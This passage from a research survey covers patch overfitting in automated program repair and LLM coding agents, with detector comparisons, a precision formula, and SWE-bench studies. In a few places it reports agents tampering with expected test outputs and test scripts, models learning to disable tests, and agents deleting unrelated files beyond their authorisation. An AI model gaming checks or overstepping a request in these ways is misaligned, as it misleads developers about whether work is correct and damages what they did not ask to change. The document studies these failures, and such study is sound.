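The formula also helps explain why ODS did so much worse on the PraPR patches. On the earlier collection, 84% of the patches it accepted were correct. On the PraPR patches for the older bugs in Defects4J, it accepted 243, of which 14 (6%) were correct. If ODS had caught wrong patches and kept correct ones at the same rates as before, the figure would still have fallen to about 34%, because correct patches were rarer. The rest of the fall came from ODS being worse at classifying these patches.

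ComPass faces the same problem. The accuracy, precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report imply that about half of their patches were correct, and that ComPass identifies roughly 88% of the correct patches and 88% of the overfitting ones. With the same accuracy on PraPR's patches, only about a quarter of those it accepted would be correct. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that ComPass would do as well on unfamiliar patches as on the kind it was trained on.

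High accuracy can hide these problems when most patches are overfitting. LLM4PatchCorrect correctly classified about 80% of the patches from the ten older tools, the highest accuracy among the five detectors that Williams and colleagues compared. Rejecting every patch would have been correct about 84% of the time.

### Judging a filter by the number of bugs fixed

Rejecting a correct patch can leave the bug unfixed, while rejecting a wrong patch may change nothing if there is no correct one to replace it. Detectors that treat rejecting a correct patch and accepting a wrong one as equally bad can therefore score well and still make a repair tool worse.

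*Enhancing APR with PRISM* (Song and Oh, 2025) presents a detector designed around this difference. PRISM uses static analysis, which examines code without running it and can cover many more possible executions than a set of tests, to see how a patch changes the program's behaviour. Two patches from the charting library show why that matters. Both replace `!= null` with `== null`. A null variable refers to no object, and using it as if it did crashes the program.

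```
Chart-1, correct                 Chart-25, wrong
if (dataset == null)             if (masd == null)
    return result;                   result = masd.getMean();
dataset.getRowCount();           return result;
```

The first patch makes the method return early when there is no dataset, which prevents a crash on the last line. The second makes the method use `masd` only when it is null, which causes a crash. When `masd` is not null, the method skips the calculation and returns null. ODS rejects both patches because they look alike. PATCH-SIM rejects the first patch, which is correct, because it makes passing tests take a different branch.

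PRISM describes a patch by 66 features, such as whether it removes a null crash or makes a method always return the same value. It then learns a logical formula that defines which combinations of features a correct patch may have. PRISM looks for the formula that rejects the largest number of wrong patches while accepting at least 90% of the correct ones in the training data.

Song and Oh applied PRISM and three other detectors to ranked lists of patches from ten repair tools. Shibboleth, one of the three, reorders the patches instead of removing any. The first three rows of the table count tool-bug pairs, so a bug that several tools fixed counts more than once.

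| | No detector | PATCH-SIM | ODS | Shibboleth | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First patch is correct | 176 | 127 | 58 | 152 | 185 |
| Correct patch among the first five | 201 | 147 | 67 | 191 | 203 |
| Correct patch anywhere in the list | 213 | 156 | 69 | 213 | 213 |
| Correct patches remaining | 589 | 392 | 160 | 589 | 582 |
| Wrong patches remaining | 1,348 | 1,125 | 277 | 1,348 | 1,019 |

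Only PRISM increased the number of correct first choices. The second row also matters because few developers will read a long list of patches. In a survey reported in *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* (2021), 72% of participants preferred to review at most five patches.

The table also shows why the share of remaining patches that are correct is a poor measure of a filter. That share was about the same after ODS (37%) and PRISM (36%), but ODS left 58 correct first choices and PRISM left 185. ODS also made the largest cut in the total number of patches a developer would read before reaching the first correct one in each list, from 609 to 100. This was largely because it had removed every correct patch from 144 of the 213 lists that had one.

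A detector had little room to improve the rankings, because 176 of the 213 lists with a correct patch already had one at the top. It could improve at most 37 lists and could worsen as many as 176. PRISM's net gain of 9 is about a quarter of the possible 37.

Song and Oh tested their own system and chose the 90% threshold because it removed the most wrong patches without reducing the number of bugs fixed. That choice may make the result look somewhat better than it would be on new bugs, though they did exclude each project's patches from the training data when testing on that project. They could not get the language-model judge to run on their data, so the comparison leaves it out.

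PRISM also cannot guarantee that a patch is correct. In a separate test on 1,829 labelled patches, it caught 34% of the wrong ones when set to keep 90% of the correct ones. At those rates, fewer than 6% of the patches it accepted from the PraPR collection would be correct. It improves a list of patches that a person will review, but it is not reliable enough to justify applying patches without review.

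Unreliable checks can also reduce the number of issues a coding agent fixes. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *EXECCRITIC*, had one agent write a test for each reported issue and another revise its patch until the test passed. The repairing agent solved 61.2% of the issues without a test, 57.3% with tests from a weaker model, and 65.3% with tests from a stronger one.

### Detectors against reading patches in random order

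Petke and colleagues had proposed that using a detector should take a developer less work than picking patches at random. Williams and colleagues tested five detectors against this standard, using 45 bugs for which the ten older tools had produced at least one correct patch. For each bug, they calculated how many patches a developer would have to pick at random for a 95% chance of seeing a correct one. They compared that number with how many the developer would have to read after using a detector, assuming that any wrong patches the detector let through came before the correct ones.

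Random picking matched or beat the best of the five detectors on 71% of the bugs, the second best, LLM4PatchCorrect, on 76%, and the worst on 96%. These figures include ties, and no detector could have beaten random picking on 16 of the bugs, because every patch for them was correct. The other 29 bugs are a fairer measure of the detectors' skill. On those, the best detector, which scores how natural the code looks, beat random picking 13 times, and LLM4PatchCorrect did so 11 times. However, for 13 of the 16 bugs with only correct patches, at least one detector rejected every patch.

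For more than half of the 45 bugs, a developer picking patches at random needed at most three picks for an 85% chance of finding a correct one, so a detector could save little work. Eight bugs had more than 25 patches each. The naturalness detector and Invalidator each beat random picking on five of these eight. LLM4PatchCorrect beat it on only one, and rejected every correct patch for five.

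## What the repair record predicts for language-model agents

Better searches and detectors removed many wrong patches but never came close to removing them all, because many different changes can pass a finite set of tests, and passing doesn't distinguish the changes people want from the rest. This is true however a repair system works, so it should also apply to coding agents. A system that accepts a change because it passes will return the first passing change its generator reaches. If that change is wrong, the error will be in behaviour the tests don't cover, since otherwise the change would have failed.

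Other automatic checks leave a similar gap. The survey *Program Repair* (2022) notes that static analysers can enforce general properties of a program but cannot establish that it does its job. A rule that a sorting program's output must be in order would still accept the empty list that GenProg produced. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) notes that the tests, scoring guides and model judges used to train coding agents are also proxies for what a person wants. People often cannot say everything they want until they see a result that lacks it.

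### How much undecidability explains

Al-Bataineh (2026), in *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair*, goes further and argues that no amount of engineering can eliminate overfitting in general. A property of programs is undecidable if no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, shows that every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack is undecidable. Meeting a given specification is normally such a property, so no algorithm, including running a finite test suite, can decide for every patched program whether it is correct.

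Overfitting can be avoided despite the undecidability theorem. The theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is always right, so any checker must accept some wrong patches or miss some correct ones. A checker that accepts a patch only when it can prove that the patch meets the specification would never accept a wrong one, but it would reject some correct ones.

Overfitting also occurs in decidable cases. With balances and amounts from 1 to 1,000, a computer could run the withdrawal program on all million pairs in moments. Al-Bataineh lists finite sets of inputs, along with loop-free code and checks up to a fixed bound, as cases where overfitting can be eliminated. But checking the outputs requires a specification of what the bank intended for each pair. The two tests don't provide one, so patches A, B and C all remain plausible.

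One of Al-Bataineh's examples has this problem. A program should reject zero and negative numbers but returns 0 for them. One of its two tests wrongly lists 0 as the correct output for −5. The unpatched program therefore passes both tests, so a repair system has no failing test to work from. A correct test would expose the fault without any advance in theory. The program's other fault is a better illustration. It involves a loop, and an automatic prover could not establish whether that loop always ends.

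The theorem also doesn't predict how often patches overfit. It applies equally to GenProg, whose plausible patches were nearly all wrong, and to the tools that Nilizadeh and colleagues tested, whose patches were mostly correct. Al-Bataineh accepts that overfitting can be reduced, and proposes reporting the proportion of inputs left unverified as a measure of risk. For the withdrawal program, two tests leave 99.9998% of the million pairs unverified, both for the correct patch and for the two wrong ones.

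### The share of accepted patches that are correct

A forecast of how often wrong patches get through needs two quantities. Let c be the probability that a candidate patch is correct, and f the probability that a wrong candidate passes the tests. Assume that correct candidates always pass. Out of many candidates, a fraction c are correct and pass, and a fraction (1 − c)f are wrong and pass. The share of accepted patches that are correct is therefore

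c / (c + (1 − c)f)

This is the detector formula from the previous section with tests in place of the detector. Suppose f is 0.05, so the tests catch 95% of wrong candidates. If c is 0.1, 1,000 candidates include 100 correct ones, which all pass, and 900 wrong ones, of which 45 pass. Of the 145 that pass, 100 are correct, or 69%. If c is 0.01, only 10 correct candidates pass, along with about 50 wrong ones, and the correct share falls to 17%.

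The older tools worked with far lower values of c, the share of candidates that are correct. SPR's standard search space averages roughly 46,000 patch templates, excluding php. Suppose one candidate in 46,000 is correct. Even if the tests reject 99% of wrong candidates, about 460 wrong patches pass as well as the correct one.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) applies this reasoning to language models that generate solutions until one passes. Each new attempt gives the model another chance to be right but does not make a wrong solution less likely to pass. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for the probability that N independent attempts yield a correct accepted solution. This probability is the share above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = c + (1 − c)f is the probability that a single attempt passes.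 As N grows, the probability of a correct accepted solution approaches the share but never exceeds it.

A mixed batch might contain 100 tasks with c at 0.1 and 100 harder ones with c at 0.01, where f is still 0.05 and the first patch that passes is accepted.

| Attempts allowed per task | Accepted patches, c = 0.1 | Accepted patches, c = 0.01 | Share of all accepted patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
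| 1 | 15 | 6 | 54% |
| 10 | 79 | 46 | 50% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 43% |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds 21 accepted patches on the easier tasks and 54 on the harder ones, where an accepted patch is least likely to be correct. In total, the number of accepted patches that are correct rises from 62 to 86, while the number that are wrong rises from 63 to 114. Whether the extra attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong patch does.

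Stroebl and colleagues tested these ideas on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems. They used the original tests to accept solutions, then checked the accepted solutions with much larger test suites. For the model Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they put c at 0.87 on easy problems and 0.13 on hard ones, with f at 0.25. By the formula, 96% of accepted solutions to the easy problems would be correct, but only 37% of those to the hard ones. When the researchers counted the harm of a wrong solution as four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they compared. They also found that weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often. A weak model therefore cannot match a strong one by making more attempts if the strong model's first attempts are right more often than the weak model's accepted solutions.

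f depends on the model as well as on the tests. Iyengar found that 1.5% of wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed HumanEval's original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding about weaker models, because Stroebl and colleagues measured how many accepted solutions were wrong, while Iyengar measured how many wrong solutions were accepted. A stronger model writes fewer wrong solutions, but a larger share of them pass. If both models solved a task one time in ten, these rates would make 88% of Vicuna's accepted solutions correct and only 26% of GPT-4o's. This is only an illustration, since averages over many problems may not hold for any single task. It suggests that a fixed test suite gives less protection against a better model on tasks that model still often fails.

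The formula fits agents less well when they revise a patch after seeing a test fail, because their attempts are no longer independent. A failure message may raise c by helping the agent understand the bug, but it may also raise f by helping the agent fit the patch to the test. The formula does not show which effect is larger.

### Six predictions

The findings on older tools suggest six predictions about agents, which are generalisations made in hindsight rather than forecasts published by the original researchers. Wu and colleagues warn that ratios measured on classical search tools are specific to those tools, so each prediction gives only the direction of an effect, not its size.

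1. Agents will continue to produce wrong patches that pass, and will produce more of them where the tests are weak, as Long and Rinard found when they compared php with less thoroughly tested programs.
2. As an agent iterates against tests it can see, a larger share of its passing patches will be wrong. This extends the finding by Stroebl and colleagues on repeated attempts, and Long and Rinard's finding that a larger search can return fewer correct patches.
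3. The damage will take whatever form is cheapest for the generator, since, as Lehman and colleagues observed of evolved programs, exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing the task. GenProg could always delete a statement. A language model can write new code just as easily, so its wrong patches should more often add something, such as a special case.
4. Added tests will prevent regressions better than they complete partial fixes, as Yu and colleagues found with Nopol.
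5. Detectors developed on one generator's patches will do worse on another's, as similarity measures and trained classifiers did on the PraPR patches that Wu and colleagues discuss.
6. Small patches will not be correct merely because they are small. Smith and colleagues found that trimming GenProg's patches did not reduce overfitting, and that RSRepair overfitted with only one edit per patch.

The first half of prediction 1 is close to certain, because any imperfect agent working with incomplete tests will sometimes produce a wrong patch that passes them. Prediction 3 is riskier because it holds only if agents fail in a different way from GenProg. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026) tested prediction 2 directly in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, which they say was inspired by the studies by Smith and Stroebl. They report that refining patches against visible tests raised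 one model's overfitting rate from 21.8% to 25.5%.

### Agents have more information than repair tools had

GenProg had only a program and its tests. An agent also has a written request, and its model was trained on many human fixes. A programmer who reads that customers cannot withdraw their full balance would not delete the overdraft check, and a model trained on programmers' work probably wouldn't either. The request and the training both raise c, the share of candidate patches that are correct, perhaps from one in tens of thousands to one in two. If c is one in two and 5% of incorrect patches pass the tests (f = 0.05), about 95% of accepted patches would be correct.

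This is a serious objection to prediction 1 as a forecast of how common wrong patches will be. It also bears on prediction 4. Yu and colleagues' method, UnsatGuided, did little for partial fixes because it took its expected outputs from the buggy program. An agent can take them from the request instead, so its tests could fail when part of the fix is missing. Prediction 6 is also somewhat weaker, because a model that has learned what good small fixes look like may get small patches right more often.

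Prophet is a precedent for how far learning from human fixes goes. It did better than SPR's fixed rules in the standard search space but lost that advantage in the largest one. Learning improved the order in which Prophet tried patches, but it could not make up for weak tests when there were many more wrong patches to try.

The request is also incomplete. It may describe only one symptom of a bug, and people rarely list the existing features they want to keep. If an agent misreads the request, it can write a patch and a test that share the same mistake, and the test will pass. Reading the request should therefore make wrong patches less common, but the remaining ones should still break the same kinds of behavior. Prediction 5 is unaffected, because a detector built for one-line edits has even less useful information when a patch changes several files.

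### Agents can change the tests

The formula treats the tests as fixed, but a coding agent can often edit them, change the scripts that run them, or search for the developers' fix. GenProg edited only the program, but its patches sometimes interfered with the testing, as when a broken php interpreter ran its own test script. In another experiment, an evolved program deleted the files that held the right answers. Those opportunities arose by accident from how the experiments were set up, whereas an agent with command-line access has such options on every task.

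The Qwen Team distinguishes wrong patches that pass because the tests are weak from those that pass because the agent has exploited something outside the program. In an automated review of one model's training runs, the team found that the agent had tampered with the tests' expected results in 3.7% of runs and with the testing scripts in 8.3%. The runs with tampering passed less often than the average run, possibly because the agent was more likely to tamper when it could not solve the task.

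This weakens prediction 4 and the part of prediction 1 that links wrong patches to test strength, because adding tests is of little use if the agent can rewrite them. It fits prediction 3, since editing a test can be easier than fixing the code. The problem may also be worse than the older record suggests. Repair tools such as GenProg started from scratch on each bug, but developers now train models on test results, and a model rewarded for exploiting a weak test may do the same on later tasks.

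### Weak tests and exceeding a request are different problems

A search program such as GenProg receives no instructions beyond the tests, so it isn't overstepping a request when it deletes a feature. Treating these deletions as an early form of overreach is therefore an interpretation. This objection doesn't affect the six predictions as claims about correctness, but it weakens the case for reading predictions 3 and 6 as forecasts of how often agents will exceed a request.

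Suppose that a customer-service manager asks an agent to let customers empty their accounts, and nothing else. The agent might make any of these changes:

| Change | Correct on every valid input | Within the request |
|---|---|---|
| Patch A, which deletes the guard | No | No |
| Patch B, which handles one balance | No | Yes, but does too little |
| Patch C, which changes `>=` to `>` | Yes | Yes |
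| Patch C, plus deleting an old backup file | Yes | No |

A perfect test suite for the withdrawal function would reject patches A and B but accept the last change, because deleting a backup does not affect withdrawals. Stronger tests can therefore prevent overreach only when the overreach breaks behaviour that the tests cover.

Research on agents makes a similar distinction. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats unrequested actions, such as deleting unrelated files, as a problem of authorisation, separate from a lack of ability. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents often exceed their authorisation while appearing to complete the task, and that checks of the final result do not reveal this.

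Wrong patches and overreach may still share a cause. Tests don't check whether untested features still work or whether the agent left alone the files it wasn't asked to change, so selecting patches by test results gives an agent no reason to avoid either kind of damage. The formula shows how this selection lets more wrong patches through as tasks get harder, but there is no comparable result for overreach. If an extra change has no effect on the tests, selection neither favours nor discourages it, and how often it occurs depends on what the model already tends to do.

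## 2024 to 2026: agents that write tests and then fit their patches to them

GenProg and its successors started from a test that failed because of the bug. A coding agent usually starts from an issue, which is a written bug report or feature request, and the project's whole repository. The repository has tests for existing behaviour but seldom one for a newly reported bug. Many agents therefore write their own test and use it to choose or revise a patch. The patch can overfit to this test, as it can to any visible test, and the test itself may be wrong.

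### SWE-bench

Most studies of these agents use *SWE-bench* (2023), a benchmark by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294. The developers had accepted all of these, and each one resolved an issue and included at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it.

For each task, the agent receives the issue, which averages 195 words, and the repository as it was before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It does not receive the developers' new tests. Once the agent has submitted a patch, the evaluation runs two groups of tests:

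- *Fail-to-pass tests* fail on the unpatched program and pass with the reference patch. They check whether the patch resolves the issue, and about 60% of tasks have only one.
- *Pass-to-pass tests* pass both before and after the reference patch. They check for regressions, and the median task has 51. The agent can find many of them in the repository but doesn't know which ones will count.

A task counts as resolved if the patch passes both groups of tests. Later audits found that these tests can also be wrong, but they are independent of the agent's own tests.

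The best model in 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Researchers often use smaller subsets. SWE-bench Lite has 300 fairly self-contained tasks, mostly bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that OpenAI selected with the help of 93 experienced developers, who removed vague issues and faulty test set-ups. In 2026, Tao and colleagues reported that GPT-5.6 resolved 81.5% of the Verified tasks.

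### Using a generated test to choose a patch

Agentless, which Xia, Deng and colleagues presented in *Agentless* (2024), takes a language model through a fixed series of steps:

1. Give the model the issue and a list of the repository's files. Narrow the search to a few files, then to functions, then to lines, and sample four sets of places to edit.
2. Write ten patches for each set, for a total of 40.
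3. Write 40 candidate tests, each of which should print "Issue reproduced" if the bug is present and "Issue resolved" if it is gone. Discard any that do not print the first message on the unpatched program, and keep the most common of the rest.
4. Run the existing tests that the unpatched program passes, leaving out any that the model expects the fix to change. Keep the patches that fail the fewest.
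5. Among these, keep the patches for which the new test prints "Issue resolved". If there are none, ignore the new test.
6. Submit the most common remaining patch.

With GPT-4o, choosing the most common patch without running any tests resolved 77 of the 300 Lite tasks. The existing tests raised this to 81 and the generated tests to 96. Choosing perfectly among the 40 patches would have resolved 126.

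The generated tests helped even though most of them failed on the developers' own fix. Agentless found a test that seemed to reproduce the bug for 213 tasks, but only 94 of those tests printed "Issue resolved" when Xia and colleagues applied that fix. One reason is that some issues leave out details a test needs, such as the exact wording of an error message.

Step 5 limits the damage from a bad test, because Agentless ignores the test if it rejects all the patches. The test does harm only when it accepts a wrong patch and rejects the right ones.

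A good test can also fail to decide between patches. Suppose a bank customer reports being unable to withdraw the last 50 in an account, and the model writes a test in which `withdraw(50, 50)` should return 0. Patch B fails this test because it handles only a balance of 100. Patch A, which removes the overdraft check, and patch C both pass it, and both also pass the existing test with the input (100, 30). The choice then depends on which patch the model wrote more often.

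### Using a generated test to revise a patch

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave a language model simple commands for searching, viewing and editing files, let it run programs, and left the order of work to it. In successful runs, GPT-4 Turbo began either by searching for the faulty code or by writing a new script to trigger the bug. From the fifth turn on, the two most common actions were editing code and running Python. The model changed the program, ran the script again and used the output to decide on the next change.

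SWE-agent uses its script to guide the search, which gives the model repeated chances to fit the patch to the script. Agentless uses its test only to filter finished patches.

SWE-agent resolved 18% of the Lite tasks. Yang and colleagues had another model classify the failures, and it attributed 52% of them to patches that were either wrong or too specific. That figure combines the two categories, so it doesn't show how many patches fixed only the reported example.

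### How many patches pass the generated test and fail the real ones

Ahmed and colleagues measured overfitting to generated tests on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. For each task, they took one finished patch from Agentless and one test from e-Otter++, a system that writes tests from issues. They counted a patch as overfitting if it passed the generated test but failed the benchmark's held-out tests.

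When a patch failed the generated test, they tried to repair the pair as follows:

1. Run the test on the old and the new code and collect the logs.
2. Ask the model whether the patch or the test is at fault, and have it rewrite that one while looking at the other.
3. Stop if the test now fails on the old code and passes on the new code.
4. Otherwise, keep the rewritten version only if it raises the pair's reward, and try again, up to 15 times.

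The reward has three equal parts:

reward = ⅓ × (test fails on old code) + ⅓ × (test passes on new code) + ⅓ × coverage

Each of the first two terms is 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the patch's added or deleted lines that the test runs.

The reward doesn't depend on the issue, so a wrong patch can get the full reward. For example, the test that asserts `withdraw(50, 50)` returns 0 fails on the old code, passes with patch A, and runs both lines that patch A deletes, so the reward is 1.

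| Model | Stage | Patches that pass the generated test | Of these, fail the held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before refinement | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After refinement | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | Before refinement | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After refinement | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

For each model, refinement produced 22 more patches that passed the generated test, but 14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's failed the held-out tests. Claude's other 8 passed, but the net gain was five resolved tasks, because one of the 8 had already passed the developers' new tests before refinement, and refinement broke the patches for two other tasks. Claude's 14 wrong patches also became harder to spot, because a reviewer would no longer see the generated test fail.

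These results fit the prediction that a larger share of passing patches will be wrong as an agent iterates against visible tests, but the evidence is limited. The overall rate rose by only three or four percentage points. Refinement also applied only to tasks on which the first patch had failed. Those tasks were probably harder than average, so new attempts without feedback might have raised the rate too. Wu and colleagues caution that they studied one refinement loop and that the result does not show that revising patches against tests always makes them worse.

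Claude could have passed by weakening the test, but in 18 of its 22 successful refinements it changed only the patch. In 3 it changed only the test. Other research has found that training models against tests can lead them to disable the tests.

### An example from Django

One of the overfitting patches was for django-12308, an issue in the web framework Django. Django's administration pages showed stored JSON data in Python's notation, so `{"foo": "bar"}` appeared as `{'foo': 'bar'}`. The generated test checked only that example. The first patch failed the test, so the model revised it to convert the value with Python's standard JSON function and show a placeholder for an empty value if the conversion failed.

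The revised patch passed the generated test. The developers' test also included a list, a plain string, a nested value, and a value that cannot be written as JSON. The page should show that last value in Python's notation, but with the revised patch it shows the placeholder, as if there were no data. The unpatched page would have shown the value, so the patch fixed the reported example but introduced a regression.

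### Hiding the test or revealing the real one

If patches overfit because the model can read the test, hiding the test should help. Ahmed and colleagues tried this by telling the model only whether its patch had passed. They then also stopped giving it hints, such as which line was most likely to be faulty.

| What the model received | Claude: new passing patches that were wrong | GPT-4o: new passing patches that were wrong |
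|---|---|---|
| Test and hints | 14 of 22 | 13 of 22 |
| Pass or fail, and hints | 13 of 18 | 12 of 17 |
| Pass or fail only | 8 of 14 | 11 of 16 |

Fewer patches passed when the test was hidden, but most of those that did were still wrong. The numbers are too small to rank the three conditions. The hidden test still counts as visible because its result guides the next attempt.

The researchers also gave the models the developers' real fail-to-pass tests. Of the patches that passed these tests, 13 of 223 from Claude (5.8%) and 22 of 194 from GPT-4o (11.3%) broke existing behaviour that the regression tests check. These rates are much lower than before, partly because the real tests are better and partly because they were no longer held out. A patch that just hard-coded the expected outputs of these tests would have counted as correct if it caused no regression. Even with this help, Claude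 resolved only about 3% more of the tasks.

### Why SWE-agent seems to overfit more than Agentless

In *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*, Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of five agents on SWE-bench Verified. They measured overfitting for two of the agents, SWE-agent and Agentless, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. SWE-agent's patch passed the agent's own test but failed the held-out tests on 17% to 26% of tasks, compared with 4% to 5% for Agentless. (The paper elsewhere gives 18% to 30% for SWE-agent.) The researchers suggest that Agentless's fixed steps make its validation more reliable.

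These percentages are shares of all the tasks for which the agent produced a patch, not just those whose patch passed the agent's own test. An agent whose patches rarely pass its own tests will therefore have a low percentage, and Agentless's patches passed less often than SWE-agent's. Counted the same way, the unrefined GPT-4o patches in the study by Ahmed and colleagues overfitted on 58 of 449 tasks, or 13%. Those patches also came from Agentless, but a different system wrote the tests. So Agentless's low percentage may have as much to do with its tests as with its fixed steps.

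In the same logs, the tests that SWE-agent and Agentless wrote triggered the reported bug on only 41% to 57% of tasks. Agents also often failed to run the relevant regression tests. Agentless ran at least some of them in 45% of cases, and another agent, MASAI, did so in 4%. AutoCodeRover always ran them because it runs the whole suite.

Ceka and colleagues also found that agents resolved fewer tasks with two to five fail-to-pass tests than tasks with at most one, although the two groups were about equally difficult for people. Tasks with more tests may require patches to implement more behaviour, or a single test may let more wrong patches through.

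### A filter that discards most of the good patches

An agent can also use its tests to decide whether to submit a patch. In *SWT-Bench*, Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024) had SWE-agent write both patches and tests with GPT-4, and kept only the patches that passed all the generated tests. Of the patches they kept, 47.8% resolved the task, more than double the share without the filter. But the filter also discarded 80% of the patches that resolved a task.

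The tests Agentless used were also unreliable, but they still helped it fix more bugs because it had 40 patches to choose from and ignored any test that rejected them all. Discarding every patch that fails such a test makes sense only if a wrong patch does much more harm than an unfixed bug.

Mündler and colleagues found little connection between fixing a bug and writing a test for it. On 276 tasks, SWE-agent reproduced 44 issues and fixed 50. It did both for 7 issues, and chance alone would give about 8. If misunderstanding the issue were the main cause of failure, the overlap should be larger. Other mistakes, such as faulty syntax or unsuitable test set-ups, may have hidden a larger overlap in a model of that period.

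### Tests written by the models of 2026

All these overfitting rates come from models released in 2024 and 2025. For newer models, the closest measurements are of the quality of the tests they write. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for 619 tasks. About a third of the patches were correct according to the benchmarks' own tests. They then asked newer agents to write tests for the same issues and ran those tests on every patch for the task.

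| Model | Reproduced the bug | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Tasks with every judgement right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 59.29% | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.11% | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.17% | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.12% | 80.24% | 40.64% | 5.98% |

"Reproduced the bug" means that the tests failed on the unpatched program and passed with the reference patch. The last column also requires the tests to accept every correct patch and reject every wrong one. This is hard to meet because a task has 133 patches on average, and misjudging one is enough to fail. Lu and colleagues also left out tasks on which most agents could easily reproduce the bug. The differences between the top three models in the last column are not statistically significant.

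The middle columns are more informative about everyday use, because a test can reject wrong patches just by being too strict. GPT-5.6's tests rejected the most wrong patches, but they also rejected, or gave no usable result for, about half of the correct ones.

The detector formula from earlier can convert these rates into the share of passing patches that are correct. If a third of the candidate patches are correct, as in this collection, about 69% of those that pass GPT-5.6's tests would be correct, rising to about 95% if four in five candidates are correct. A strong model working on ordinary tasks may therefore overfit much less often than the models of 2024. This is only a rough estimate, because the patches came from many agents, and a model's own wrong patches may be more likely to pass its own tests.

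One of GPT-5.6's tests, for the web server Caddy, contained both kinds of mistake. Because of a bug, Caddy failed to start when its `default_bind` setting listed more than one network address. The test reproduced the bug and accepted the reference patch. But it didn't check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted a patch that they reject. It also required an error when the setting was empty, so it rejected a correct patch. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty setting, so the official tests may be too strict about the order.

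### When a wrong test spoils a good patch

A test that rejects a correct patch can lead an agent to revise the patch until it is wrong. That may be why a weaker model's tests lowered the number of issues resolved in the study by Tao and colleagues. In that study, the agent that wrote the tests never saw the patch, and the repairing agent could not change the tests. This makes a patch and its test less likely to share a mistake, such as overlooking empty lists, though both agents could still misread the issue in the same way.

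The researchers kept the same repairing agent, based on a small Qwen model, and changed only the source of the tests.

| Source of the tests | Tests that fail on the bug and accept the reference patch | Verified tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | – | 61.2% |
| Qwen | 22.2% | 57.3% |
| Qwen, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| The benchmark's fail-to-pass tests | All | 69.4% |

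The agent resolved more tasks as the tests improved. GPT-5.6 also did better with its own tests, resolving 85.7% of the Verified tasks instead of 81.5%.

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, GPT-5.6 gained much less, from 61.6% to 62.3%, although it reached 73.4% with the real tests. Pro tasks have a median of three fail-to-pass tests, compared with one in Verified. Tao and colleagues suggest that a generated test aimed at one behaviour may leave the others unchecked, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

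## 2025 and 2026: checking whether benchmark solutions are right

Most studies of coding agents so far have used SWE-bench's own tests to judge which patches are right. Developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so a wrong patch can pass them and a right one can fail. Companies also have a commercial interest in the results. They submit most of the entries on the public rankings and don't have to explain how they got their scores, as Martinez and Franch (2026) report in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*. From 2025 on, several groups rechecked patches that the benchmark had counted as solutions.

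### Tests that the benchmark leaves out

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) rechecked 877 such patches that three agents (CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands) had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. Wang and colleagues also ran the rest of each project's tests, except those that check coding conventions rather than behaviour. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch reliably passed. One changed how the web framework Django encodes session data and failed a test of the function that decodes it. Without these patches, the agents' scores fall by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points.

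### How PatchDiff finds a difference between two patches

A patch can pass every test in the project and still behave differently from the reference patch. To find such cases, the researchers built PatchDiff, a differential testing tool that uses a language model to write the tests:

1. Skip the patch if its code matches the reference patch apart from comments.
2. Run the project's tests on both patched versions and record the chain of function calls from each test to the changed code. In each chain, mark the first function that belongs to the program and not to the tests. The developers call this function directly in their tests, so they probably have definite expectations of it.
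3. Choose up to ten of the marked functions, starting with those closest to the changed code.
4. For each one, give the model both patches, the relevant code and an example chain of calls from each version. Ask it to work out how the patches differ and to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. Take ten answers.
5. If a test fails with both patches, ask the model to repair it, at most twice.
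6. Discard tests that exercise other functions. Run the rest 20 times on each version, and keep a test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

Older tools generate inputs without analyzing how the two patches differ. In the withdrawal example, patch B is wrong on only 999 of the million pairs of balances and amounts from 1 to 1,000, so random inputs can easily miss the error. A model that reads patch B can identify the special case for 100 and try 50 instead.

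The researchers also tried two existing test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, on the 133 patches where those tools could run. PatchDiff found a difference for 56 of these patches, and the other tools found none, partly because CoverUp produced a working test for only 40 patches and Pynguin for only 3.

| Agent | Patches counted as solutions | Fail the project's full tests | Behave differently from the reference patch |
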